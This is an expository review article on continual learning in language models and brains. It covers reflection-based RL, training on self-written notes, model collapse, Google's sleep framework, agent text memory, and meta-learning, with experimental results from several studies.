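Writing a reflection helped in all six cases, by between 1 and 28 points. Qwen3-4B had the most impressive result, an 81-point gain in Sokoban, but it achieved about two thirds of that gain without reflection. In FrozenLake, however, the same model did much worse when it retried without reflecting than it did with ordinary RL.

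Reflection may have helped partly because the model that reflected didn't see its failed attempt when it tried again. It was given only the task and its reflection, while the other model was given its whole first attempt. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's teacher was more likely to repeat a mistake when it was shown the original attempt. Showing the attempt raised the share of answers that produced the same output as the first attempt from 10% to 30% before training, and it lowered the trained model's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. A short summary of the feedback might therefore work as well as a reflection, but Shi and colleagues didn't test one.

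The results from R³L are mixed too. With Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld, removing reflection lowered success only from 93% to 89%, compared with 72% for ordinary RL. Most of the gain there probably came from giving successes more weight. But on grade-school maths, removing reflection lowered accuracy from 72% to 56%, so reflection accounted for well over half of the gain.

Reflection rarely replaces rewards in these methods. Experiential RL, R³L, ReflectRL and ECOS all add it to reward-based training, and Shalev and colleagues used RL to train models to reflect. GEPA changes prompts instead of training the model, but it keeps a new prompt only if scores improve. SDPO depends least on rewards, since it can learn from error messages before any attempt has succeeded. But combining it with ordinary RL worked better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model, which judged its own mistakes less reliably.

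The experiments partly support Karpathy's objection to RL, because a review often helps a model learn more from the same number of attempts. But a model's review can be wrong, and outcomes provide a way to check it. When Zhang and colleagues stopped using outcomes to correct the teacher and reward skill writing, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld fell by 6.5 points.

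## Can a model turn what it reads and experiences into lasting knowledge?

A language model can usually answer questions about a document in its current input, but it loses the document when the conversation ends. The obvious way to make the knowledge last is to train the model's weights on the document, but this can fail when there isn't much text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, using 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 39.5% right before training on the texts and fewer afterward.

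Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a small, unusual collection may have damaged the model's general command of English. The articles also expressed each fact in only one or two ways, but models seem to need hundreds or thousands of versions of a fact to learn it reliably.

### Why training on a text isn't studying it

Training on a text makes a model better at predicting the next word, but doesn't make it work out what the text implies. One result is the "reversal curse". A model trained on the sentence "Marta Oyelaran founded the Kestrel Museum" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to answer "Who founded the Kestrel Museum?"

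In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this kind of training with in-context learning. They invented facts that the models couldn't already know and presented the same facts either in the input or through training. The models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from facts in their input, for example when a question reversed a relation or required combining two statements. But models that learned the facts through training could also handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. The researchers then put the facts in a model's input, had it write down inferences, and added these to the training text, which improved what models learned from training.

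A model can therefore often work out the consequences of a text while reading it, but ordinary training doesn't store them. Karpathy made a similar point when talking to Patel. He treats a book as "a set of prompts for me to do synthetic data generation", meaning text that the learner produces. He thinks a reader gains knowledge by manipulating the information, for instance by arguing about the book with friends. He wanted a stage of pretraining in which a model thinks through the material and reconciles it with what it already knows, and he said that language models had no equivalent. But researchers had by then tried methods quite close to this.

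### Training on notes about a text

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write training text for Llama from the articles, with a method they call EntiGraph. GPT-4 first lists the important people, places and ideas in an article. It then takes two or three of them at a time and, with the article in its input, writes about how they are related. An article with 30 such items would have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so one short article can produce a lot of varied text. In total, GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token in the original articles.

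| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.5% |
| Trained on the notes | 56.2% |
| No extra training, but able to look up the articles | 60.4% |
| Trained on the notes and able to look up the articles | 62.6% |

Training on the notes gave the model 80% of the benefit of looking up the articles. Training on paraphrases of the articles helped much less. Accuracy rose so slowly as they added more paraphrased text that Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens.

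The notes contained no facts that weren't in the articles or implied by them, so it may seem odd that they helped. Lombrozo's answer to the same puzzle about human thinking was that knowledge can be easier or harder to use depending on its form. Yang and colleagues make this precise with a simple model of the articles as a set of linked items. One sentence links A to B and another links B to C. A learner that only memorises what it reads will know those two links but not the link between A and C. A note about A and C supplies the missing one. After $t$ notes, the share of all possible links that the learner knows is roughly

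$$p+C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu_k\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the articles state outright, and $C$ is the share that a reader could work out by chaining statements together. Some of these links come up more often than others. A single note has probability $a_k$ of supplying a link of type $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the proportion of links of that type. If $a_k$ is 0.01, for example, a link has a 37% chance of still being missing after 100 notes. Progress is therefore fast at first, while the notes cover the common links, and slow later. It levels off at $p+C$ because the notes can't supply facts that the articles don't imply. A curve of this shape closely fitted Llama's accuracy as the notes accumulated.

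GPT-4 is a more capable model than Llama 3 8B, but what it already knew about the books can't fully explain Llama's score after training. Without the articles, GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly, less than Llama did after training. However, the experiment doesn't show that Llama could have written equally useful notes itself.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own learning strategies for each document, then apply them one at a time to produce new training text. *EVE* (2026), which uses this method on documents about Earth observation, gives the prompt for the second step. The prompt contains one strategy, one piece of text, and an instruction to return only the resulting document.

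After training with Active Reading, a model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues report this as a 313% improvement over training on the plain documents, which implies that plain training gave about 16%. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, the model scored 26% with Active Reading and about 10% with plain training. It still got about three in four of these questions wrong, so the method is far from a complete replacement for access to the document.

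It also takes a very large amount of text. Lin and colleagues trained another model of the same size on a trillion generated tokens, and it answered factual questions better than models with hundreds of billions of weights. By comparison, Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens of language.

### Learning to write better notes

Notes can read well and still teach a model very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced SEAL, a method that rewards a model for how much its notes teach it. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes. A separate copy of the model trains on each set, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If a copy answers better than it did before training, SEAL rewards the notes it trained on, and the model becomes more likely to write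 similar ones.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested SEAL alongside their own method in *Language Models Need Sleep*. The model answered 31.9% of questions correctly without having read the passages, 33.4% after training on a passage directly, and 46.7% after training on notes it had learned to write. When it had to learn 200 passages together, it answered 32.0% correctly with direct training and 43.2% with SEAL.

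SEAL uses reinforcement learning for the kind of task Karpathy thought it suited least. But it rewards a method of studying, and the facts themselves enter the weights through ordinary word prediction. The student in the earlier example similarly learns from success which methods to try, then carries them out by reasoning. SEAL's reward training requires someone to supply questions about the passages, and training a fresh copy of the model for every set of notes takes a lot of computing.

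### Why a model's own text can narrow its output

Karpathy warned that a model will get much worse if it keeps training on its own reflections. If you ask a model to think about a chapter ten times, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are much the same. He called such models "silently collapsed" because the problem doesn't show in any single answer. For example, he said ChatGPT seemed to tell only about three jokes.

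Some narrowing would happen even if a model began with plenty of variety. Suppose it has three ways of explaining a proof, which it uses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. It writes ten explanations, then trains until it uses each way as often as it appeared in those ten. There is a 35% chance that the rarest way didn't appear at all, and if so the model has lost it for good. We can measure variety as the chance $D$ that two of its explanations differ, which starts at 0.54. If the model writes $n$ explanations in each round, then on average

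$$D_{\text{next}}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)D$$

After ten rounds, $D$ falls to about 0.19 with ten explanations per round but hardly changes with a thousand, so chance alone narrows the text slowly when there is a lot of it. Narrowing is much faster if the model starts out repetitive, or if engineers keep only the answers that a judge rates highest.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one, and reported that rarer kinds of content gradually disappeared. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data reduced the damage considerably. Behrouz and colleagues describe a related problem with self-distillation. Jeonghye Kim and colleagues found that when the teacher had seen a full solution to a maths problem, the learner stopped expressing uncertainty in its reasoning. The learner improved quickly on familiar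 kinds of problem, but its performance on unfamiliar ones fell by as much as 40%.

EntiGraph avoids much of this trouble. Each note covers a different pair or triple from the list, so variety doesn't depend on GPT-4 generating new ideas about the same article. GPT-4 also had the original article in its input when it wrote each note, and Llama was trained on the notes mixed with ordinary web text. SEAL and Active Reading leave more of the content up to the model, so using them repeatedly could be riskier.

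Engineers could also directly reward a model for variety. Karpathy thought this might work, but he also thought a model pushed too hard might drift into rare words or a language of its own. He suspected that AI companies hadn't tried very hard to increase variety because most of their customers' tasks don't need it. He also thought that people return to the same thoughts more as they age, and that talking to others helps prevent this.

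### Protecting old knowledge

A model that learns from its own varied notes can still forget what it knew before. Two earlier DeepMind methods, both partly inspired by the brain, deal with this in different ways.

The company's 2015 agent for Atari video games used experience replay. It stored its recent play and trained on random samples of it, instead of only on what had just happened. Successive moments in a game look nearly the same, so learning from them in order would be like giving the small bird network a long run of lessons about penguins. In Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball to knock out bricks, the agent's score fell from about 317 to 10 when the researchers removed replay. This kind of replay was much simpler than what happens in a hippocampus. Long-Ji Lin had already used it in machine learning in 1992.

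Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, doesn't need to store old data. It makes the weights that matter most to old tasks harder to change, by training on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. In the second, $\theta_i^{*}$ is a weight's old value, $F_i$ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. In the bird network, the answer for robins depends on the "bird" and "robin" weights, which both start at 0.5. If $\lambda$ is large, these two weights hardly change during training on penguins, so nearly all the change goes into the "penguin" weight. It falls to about −0.5, which gives the right answer of 0 for penguins and leaves the answer for robins at 1.

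This works less well as tasks accumulate, because more and more weights become hard to change and the network runs out of capacity for new ones. Google's sleep framework is meant to solve that problem by adding new weights to the model.

### How the sleep framework works

Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with amnesia like H.M.'s, because nothing moves information from a model's current input into its weights. Google Research announced the group's proposed solution in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026.

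The proposal builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another. In the version with sleep, the model has a chain of weight blocks that update at different rates. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the first updates ten times for each update of the second. The faster block learns new material quickly but also overwrites it quickly.

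The model therefore sleeps just before the fast block is due to change. It computes the block's next update but doesn't apply it yet. The current model serves as the teacher. The student is a copy with the update applied and a small group of new weights added to the slower block. Training changes only these new weights, until the student behaves as much like the teacher as possible. The new weights then hold the knowledge that the update would otherwise have erased, and the model applies the update. It also clears the small groups of weights that the fast block collected in earlier sleeps, so the block can reuse them.

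The student learns in two ways. First, it writes its own text, and the teacher's probabilities show which tokens the teacher would have preferred. With this method alone, the student gained knowledge but didn't use it well, so Behrouz and colleagues added reinforcement learning. The student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and continues it. A judge model rewards the continuation for having the same meaning as the teacher's version, and a simple formula rewards it for similar wording. If both versions are 20 tokens long and four tokens would have to change to make them match, the score for wording is $1-4/20=0.8$.

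The second phase of sleep, "dreaming", extends SEAL. The model writes texts based on recent material. As it writes, it also uses a randomly chosen group of its weights, which may be unrelated to the subject, to encourage unexpected combinations. It keeps the texts that would change its weights most, plus a few at random. A separate copy of the model trains on each text, and the text receives a reward if that copy then does better on a test.

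This process resembles studying more than dreaming. The model writes practice material, trains on it and is then tested, but someone still has to provide the test.

### Did sleep help?

The most relevant results concern forgetting. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages that weren't in their pretraining data. A model that relied only on in-context learning lost most of its progress when it learned one language after the other. A model with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately, and models with one or two stages fell in between. In another experiment, models sorted three sets of short texts into a growing number of categories, up to 150 for customer requests. The sleep method was more accurate on all three sets than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods.

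Behrouz and colleagues also report that the model had near-perfect scores on questions about texts as long as 10 million tokens, while the scores of similar models dropped sharply after about a million. But the model had been trained specifically for this kind of question, and it did much worse without that training.

The improvement in reasoning was smaller. On three maths competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.4% before extra training, 63.1% after ordinary RL and 64.8% after sleep training. Sleep training took 100 steps and RL took 500, though the steps don't use equal amounts of compute. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so a gap of less than two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

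The results on a set of visual puzzles need similar caution. The sleep method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and 0% for in-context learning. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles, chosen from those that models could solve, and five dreams for each. The sleep method's lead over SEAL is therefore only 3 dreams out of 40.

### Which parts of sleep mattered?

Behrouz and colleagues took most of their terms from sleep research, but some parts of their method have no counterpart there. They ran ablations, removing several parts in turn to see how much each contributed. In the table, "facts" is the test of learning 200 passages at once, and "maths" is the average for Qwen3-8B on the three competitions.

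| Part of the method | Idea behind it | Test | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | Dreaming in REM sleep | Facts | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| Four speeds of memory instead of two | Gradual consolidation | Facts | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Random weights during dreaming | Dreams that combine unrelated memories | Facts | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Choosing texts by their effect on the weights | Machine learning | Facts | 46.2% | 45.2% |
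| New weights | Growth of new connections | Maths | 64.8% | 63.7% |
| Learning to imitate the teacher | Machine learning | Maths | 64.8% | 63.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement in learning facts. But SEAL already used the main part of dreaming, training on self-written texts chosen by reward, and reached 43.2% on the same test without any sleep. The other changes add one or two points each, differences that chance alone could produce on a test of 974 questions.

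Without dreaming, the model still scored 36.2%, about four points more than with ordinary training on the passages. Consolidation therefore seems to help a little with learning new facts. It does much more to reduce forgetting, as shown by the translation results, which improved with each added stage. On the sorting tasks, a model with a separate consolidation step also did better than one with several speeds of memory but no such step.

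This supports the general principle behind complementary learning systems, that a fast learner should pass its knowledge on to a slower one before losing it. It gives weaker support for copying sleep itself, because the framework's fixed sleep schedule, frozen old weights and use of spare weights for new knowledge are engineering choices. Behrouz and colleagues also liken clearing the fast block's extra weights to synaptic pruning during sleep, but report no test of whether that step matters.

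### Memory kept as text

The weights of most AI agents in use today don't change from day to day. Instead, the agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of each session. Anthropic has a feature for these agents called dreaming. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it is a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the agent's notes.

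Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares this problem to the work of the hippocampus, which has to capture experiences before it is clear which will be useful. A Korean summary of Anthropic's tests, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports mixed results. On 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a search tool and an organised set of linked notes, and 53% with search alone. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the notes had no clear benefit. Unchecked guesses and outdated entries in an agent's notes also interfered with its later work.

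### Do distorted dreams help?

Real dreams distort the experiences they draw on, and in 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that they do so to keep the brain from overfitting, which means learning particular details so closely that it does badly in new situations. A day's experience is a small and repetitive sample, so a brain that learned from it too exactly would overfit. Engineers often add noise to a neural network's training data for the same reason. Patel mentioned Hoel's idea to Karpathy, who found it interesting and thought the brain might have some such way of keeping its thoughts varied.

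In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested Hoel's hypothesis on an agent with a text memory. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it read the day's transcript and rewrote its memory. The memory had a size limit, so the agent could keep only about 15% of the first day.

In some runs, Zou altered between 5% and 40% of the messages in the transcript before the agent read it. One kind of alteration changed details to plausible wrong ones or substituted a message from an earlier day. The other inserted passages or stray words from *Moby-Dick*. There were ten conditions, including one with an unaltered transcript and one in which the agent never rewrote its memory. Zou ran each condition with three different histories, for 30 runs.

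After ten nights, the agent answered questions about what the user had said. It got 76% right if it had rewritten its memory each night from accurate transcripts, and 14% right if it had only kept the most recent messages. Wrong details in 40% of messages lowered the score to 60%, while the same amount of text from *Moby-Dick* left it at 76%.

Hoel's hypothesis is mainly about new situations, so Zou also tested whether the agent could apply what it had learned. In one history, the user never had more than about 15 minutes at a time, but this came out only indirectly, for example when they had to leave a plant half repotted with its roots exposed. A good agent would later split an unrelated task into short parts without being asked. When the new task was of a different kind from the original conversations, the agent acted on 53% of such facts with accurate transcripts and 36% to 44% with altered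 ones. No kind or amount of distortion improved on accurate replay.

Each history contained only 12 of these facts and the results varied widely between histories, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But Zou argues that the experiment isn't a fair test of the hypothesis for a more basic reason. Hoel had in mind a learner that knows only its own experience and so has nothing else to compare a dream with. Claude had already read a huge amount of text in pretraining, so it could easily tell that a passage of *Moby-Dick* didn't belong in a conversation about houseplants. In one run with 40% random text, its memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and nothing from the novel, although nobody had told it to expect corruption. Its ability to apply a fact to a new task probably came from pretraining as well.

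The test also differs from Hoel's account in that the agent's weights never changed. Noise prevents overfitting by stopping a network's weights from fitting a few examples too closely. An agent that writes notes and reads them the next day can make mistakes, but it isn't clear that it can overfit in this sense. Zou plans to train the weights of a small open model each night on accurate or altered transcripts, which would be a better test. Other options are to train a small model from scratch only on its simulated days, or to set those days in an invented world where common knowledge doesn't help in spotting what is false.

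The results for wrong details matter for ordinary agents, whether or not Hoel is right. Many answers appeared in more than one message, so the agent could often have found the right version elsewhere in the transcript. When some of these messages were altered but at least one was intact, it answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% when nothing was altered. It had stored the plausible mistakes as facts and could not distinguish them from correct details the next day.

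## Must several kinds of learning be built in, or can one training method produce them?

Engineers added reflection steps, self-written notes and sleep phases to language models by hand, but in-context learning appeared on its own in models trained only to predict the next word. If one training method can produce a second kind of learning, it may be able to produce others, and engineers could then work on the training data instead of building separate learning systems.

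Dupoux and colleagues would rather build in separate systems, with a controller to switch between them. So far, only the first approach has experimental results, most of them on small tasks.

### How one learning algorithm can produce another

Meta-learning is slow training that produces a system able to learn quickly by another process. The psychologist Harry Harlow described an early example in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. It had six tries with each pair, and the experimenter sometimes swapped the objects' positions between tries. At first the monkeys were slow to settle on the right object. After more than 250 pairs, they needed only one try. They stuck with the first object they picked if it had food under it, and switched if it didn't.

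Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, worked with colleagues at DeepMind to produce the same effect in a neural network. Their simplest task had two levers, each of which paid out with some fixed probability. They used a recurrent network, which passes its own activity on from each step to the next:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1})$$

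Here $h_t$ is the network's activity at step $t$, $o_t$ is its current observation, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its last action and reward. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusted the weights $\theta$ over a long series of problems, each with different payout rates. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the network new problems. On each, it tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for this task.

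The original RL algorithm can't have done this learning, because it works by changing weights and the weights were now fixed. But when the left lever gives no reward, that result still enters the network at the next step and changes its activity, which can make it more likely to choose the right lever. Training had therefore produced a second learning algorithm that runs entirely in the network's activity. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) had proposed this idea at about the same time.

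The second algorithm can suit the tasks better than the one that produced it. In one version of the lever problem, the two payout rates always added up to 1. Suppose a learner knows nothing else about the rates, and the left lever fails to pay on the first try. Its best estimate for the left lever falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so its estimate for the right lever rises to 2/3. If the rates were unrelated, it would have learned nothing about the right lever. A network trained on linked levers found the better lever faster than a network trained on unrelated levers.

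Another network learned to adjust how fast it learned. The payout rates stayed the same for 100 trials in one period and switched every 25 trials in another. In the earlier formula for learning from reward, a high learning rate $\alpha$ is useful when the world keeps changing and a low one when it is stable. Fitting that formula to the network's choices gave a higher $\alpha$ in the changeable period, as it had for people's choices in the original experiment.

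Wang and Kurth-Nelson also converted Harlow's task into pictures on a simulated screen. Their team trained 50 networks, and 14 reached top performance. On average, those 14 learned each new pair in one try after training, so meta-learning is possible in this task but far from guaranteed.

The two-step task produced the result most relevant to Karpathy's claim. A model-free algorithm trained the network, but once its weights were fixed, the network made choices that looked model-based. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that something similar happens in the brain, where dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. If so, a person might solve a problem without using reinforcement learning in Karpathy's sense, even though reinforcement learning helped build the system she uses.

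The theory makes testable predictions. For example, disrupting dopamine early in training should stop an animal from learning to plan in such tasks. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports support for a related prediction in mice. Blocking synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, prevented the mice from becoming better learners over many sessions, but mice that were already experts could still learn from one trial to the next.

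### Why fast learning needs slow learning

In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) argue that fast learning always depends on earlier, slower learning. They say early game-playing programs needed so much practice for two reasons. The programs had to change their weights a little at a time to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and they began with few assumptions about what they would have to learn, which left a huge range of possibilities to rule out.

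Meta-learning deals with the second problem by providing useful assumptions. Someone who can use a new phone within minutes has years of experience with other phones. Harlow's monkeys likewise learned each new pair in one try, but only after at least 1,500 tries with other pairs.

A program can avoid the first problem by storing individual experiences and looking up similar ones when it has to choose. This technique, called episodic RL, lets the program use an experience immediately. But the program must still learn to judge which situations are similar, and it learns this slowly, by adjusting its weights.

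Botvinick and colleagues extend the argument to evolution, which they describe as the slowest learning process. Evolution shapes the brain's structure, which makes learning within a lifetime faster, and that learning speeds up later learning. On this view, even a built-in learning system is the product of training. Engineers still have to decide which parts to design and which to leave to training, but the brain's built-in parts don't show that engineers must design them by hand.

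A network that learns a new task in one try may first have needed training on thousands of related tasks, and the assumptions it learned from them help only if they fit the new task. For example, a network that had learned to expect linked levers would draw the wrong conclusion about the second lever if the two were unrelated.

### How predicting words leads to learning in context

A large collection of text contains many facts that appear in only one document. Suppose a story begins by explaining that people in an invented country pay with coins called tolus, and some pages later a character counts out "three tolus". A model that has never seen the word outside this story can predict it there only by using the earlier passage.

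Memorising the word "tolus" would help the model with this one story, but changing its weights to make it better at finding and reusing earlier information would help with millions of documents. Training therefore favours the more general ability. Each document is in effect a small new task with its own facts, much like a new pair of levers. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, discuss the idea that next-word prediction on a large enough scale amounts to a kind of meta-learning. They add that it is less clear why language models also become good at combining rules they have just seen.

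If this explanation is right, the balance between the two kinds of learning should depend on how repetitive the training data is. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) tested this in people and small transformers. Each trial showed a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven numbers, and a picture in the middle that matched one in the ring. The right answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they saw the correct answer after every trial.

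A learner could work out the rule, which is in-context learning because the answer then comes from the ring. Or it could memorise which number went with each picture, which is in-weight learning, the kind that changes the weights. The researchers varied how often each picture appeared in the middle, using a formula in which the $k$-th most common picture has a frequency proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k^{\alpha}}$$

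With $\alpha=0$ every picture is equally common, while with $\alpha=4$ the most common one appears about 92% of the time. After training, the researchers tested people on new pictures, where only the rule would help, and on familiar pictures surrounded by new ones, where only memory would help.

| Training of human participants | New pictures (rule needed) | Familiar pictures (memory needed) |
|---|---|---|
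| All pictures equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| One picture far more common than the rest | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The transformers showed the same pattern even more strongly, learning the rule from varied examples and memorising repeated ones. A suitable mixture of varied and repeated examples let people and transformers learn in both ways.

The experiment also found that people learned better when the varied examples came early, while the order made no difference to the transformers. Two other kinds of network learned the training task but not the rule. One of them was the type of recurrent network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had used successfully, so a network's ability to learn in context seems to depend on both its design and its training. Engineers therefore still have to choose a suitable network, even when a kind of learning emerges from training.

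### Two kinds of learning in one network

People learn differently depending on whether a task has a simple rule. In one earlier experiment, people sorted items into two categories. When a single feature decided the category, such as the length of a line, they learned better if they saw the examples of one category before those of the other. When the category depended on a combination of length and angle that was hard to put into words, they learned better from a random mixture. The differences were modest, about half a standard deviation in the first case and about a third in the second.

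Psychologists have often explained this with two separate systems, one that tests explicit rules and another that learns gradually. Russin and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network could show both patterns. They first trained a transformer from scratch on the sorting task, so that it could learn only by changing its weights. Whether or not there was a simple rule, it learned better when the examples were mixed randomly than when they came in blocks. With blocks, it forgot much of what it had learned about the first category, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

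Russin and colleagues then trained a network on 12,000 other sorting tasks, all with simple rules and examples presented in blocks. With its weights fixed, this network could learn a new rule from examples in its input, and it did better when they came in blocks. It did poorly when there was no simple rule. When the researchers let it also learn by changing its weights, it reproduced both human patterns.

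The two kinds of learning interact because larger output errors change the weights more, as in the small bird network. Suppose the right answer is 1. A network that has worked out the rule from its input might output 0.95, an error of 0.05. A network that hasn't might output 0.5, an error ten times as large, so its weights would change ten times as much. The weights therefore hardly change when in-context learning succeeds, but when it fails, the errors are larger and in-weight learning takes over, without anything outside the network switching between them.

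A second task tested whether the network could combine what it had learned. People learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined the column and the kind of animal determined the row, or the reverse. Someone who knows the column for blue things and the row for alligators can place a blue alligator without having seen one. People saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. When related examples were grouped together, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples were mixed.

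The network that could learn only through its weights memorised mixed examples but failed on the new combinations. A network that had meta-learned on similar tasks could place the new combinations, and it again did better with blocked examples. Russin and colleagues also rotated the grid so that no simple rule worked. They predicted that people would then learn better from mixed examples, but the original experiment hadn't tested this.

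The networks learned better from blocks partly because the researchers had trained them on blocks. Russin and colleagues confirmed that changing the training tasks could remove the effect. These experiments therefore show that one network can learn as people do, but not why people learn that way. Their results with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are more informative in this respect because nobody had trained those models for the task. Both models placed new combinations well, did better with blocked examples, and did poorly on the rotated grid. Newer models may do better on the rotated grid.

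This approach could also explain some of the dissociations that led researchers to propose separate systems. If the network's weights can't change, it can still learn a rule from its input but will retain nothing. If something blocks its access to the examples, it learns more slowly but retains more. A single network can therefore lose either kind of learning and keep the other. But this doesn't explain why damage to the hippocampus has different effects from damage to the basal ganglia, because the network has no separate regions. Russin and colleagues accept that their networks are probably too uniform to be realistic, and they expect the prefrontal cortex to have a special role in in-context learning.

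### Learning in context doesn't last

When Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave their network a new problem, they reset its activity. If they later gave it the same two levers, it would have to learn again which one was better. A language model likewise loses what it learned in context when a conversation ends, unless something has stored it.

Ordinary training may be worst at storing what a model learns most easily in context. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking their network's access to some of the examples in its input. The more examples they blocked, the longer the network took to learn the task and the more errors it made. But it also remembered more when they later removed all the examples, because the extra errors had changed its weights.

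The same trade-off appears in people. In picture-learning tasks like the one Collins studied, brain recordings show smaller prediction-error signals when there are few enough pictures to hold in working memory. People later remember more of what they learned when there were too many pictures to hold.

A system that is good at learning in context therefore needs another way to keep what it learns. Botvinick and colleagues describe a method that adds a memory to a meta-learning network. The memory stores the network's activity patterns together with the situations in which they occurred. When the network is later in a familiar situation, it restores the old pattern and can use its earlier solution at once. The design was inspired by evidence that the brain's memory for events can restore earlier activity in the cortex. The network can learn when to use the memory, but the researchers had to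 build in the memory itself.

Agents that keep notes in files have a cruder memory of this kind, while the sleep framework tries to move knowledge into the model's weights. In each case, engineers designed the step that stores what the model has learned. So far, training has produced in-context learning much more readily than a way to retain what is learned in context.

### A design with three systems

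Dupoux and colleagues want to build in more of the structure. In their proposal, System A learns by observation and minimises its prediction errors, while System B learns by action and maximises its reward. System M controls which of them is learning or acting and what information each receives.

System A can help System B by narrowing its search. A robot may have 200 ways to move its joints. Even with only two positions for each, it would have about $10^{60}$ possible poses, far too many to try. By observing, System A can learn which movements tend to go together and which features of a scene matter. It can also learn to predict the results of actions, so that System B can compare several plans before trying one. Its prediction errors can also serve as a curiosity reward that leads System B to explore whatever System A can't yet predict.

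System B can help System A by collecting better data for it. Even a newborn turns towards faces and voices. An agent that can move around can look at an object from another side, and one that can push things can find out what causes what. System A also gains useful data when System B is only pursuing its own goals.

Imitation shows why learning by watching and learning by trying have to work together. A child who watches someone open a jar sees only how that person's hands move. To copy the action, she has to work out which movements of her own hands would have the same effect, which probably takes several rounds of watching and trying. Robotics engineers often avoid this problem by having a person operate the robot directly, which provides the right movements but limits how many skills the robot can learn.

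Engineers now decide when a language model should learn by prediction and when it should learn from rewards. System M would make this decision instead, using simple internal signals such as uncertainty, prediction error and how fast learning is progressing. It could also react to important features of the world, such as a face looking at it or a steep drop, and to signals from a body, such as low energy. If System B kept failing, for example, System M might have it stop and watch someone else. In a sleep-like state, System M could shut off the senses and muscles and send old experiences to both systems to learn from again.

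Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's basic rules should be hardwired, that is, fixed throughout the agent's life. Otherwise the three systems have trouble getting started, because System A needs data that System B collects, System B needs System A's description of the world, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals avoid this problem because they are born with a partly organised brain and inherited tendencies to attend to certain things. A fixed System M could likewise guide learning before the other two systems had learned anything.

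One objection to a fixed controller is that people learn new ways of learning, for instance at school. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed controller may seem extreme, but reply that it could still support such learning by detecting when someone is teaching and sending the lesson to System A or B. That would explain how a pupil learns from a teacher, but it is less clear how it would explain a student learning to test herself instead of rereading.

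Engineers wouldn't have to write System M's rules themselves. An outer search, modelled on evolution, would find a set of numbers $\phi$ that acts like a genome and specifies all of System M and the starting state of the other two:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\,B_0,\dots,B_K)\quad\text{where}\quad (A_{i+1},B_{i+1})=\text{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,\text{world})$$

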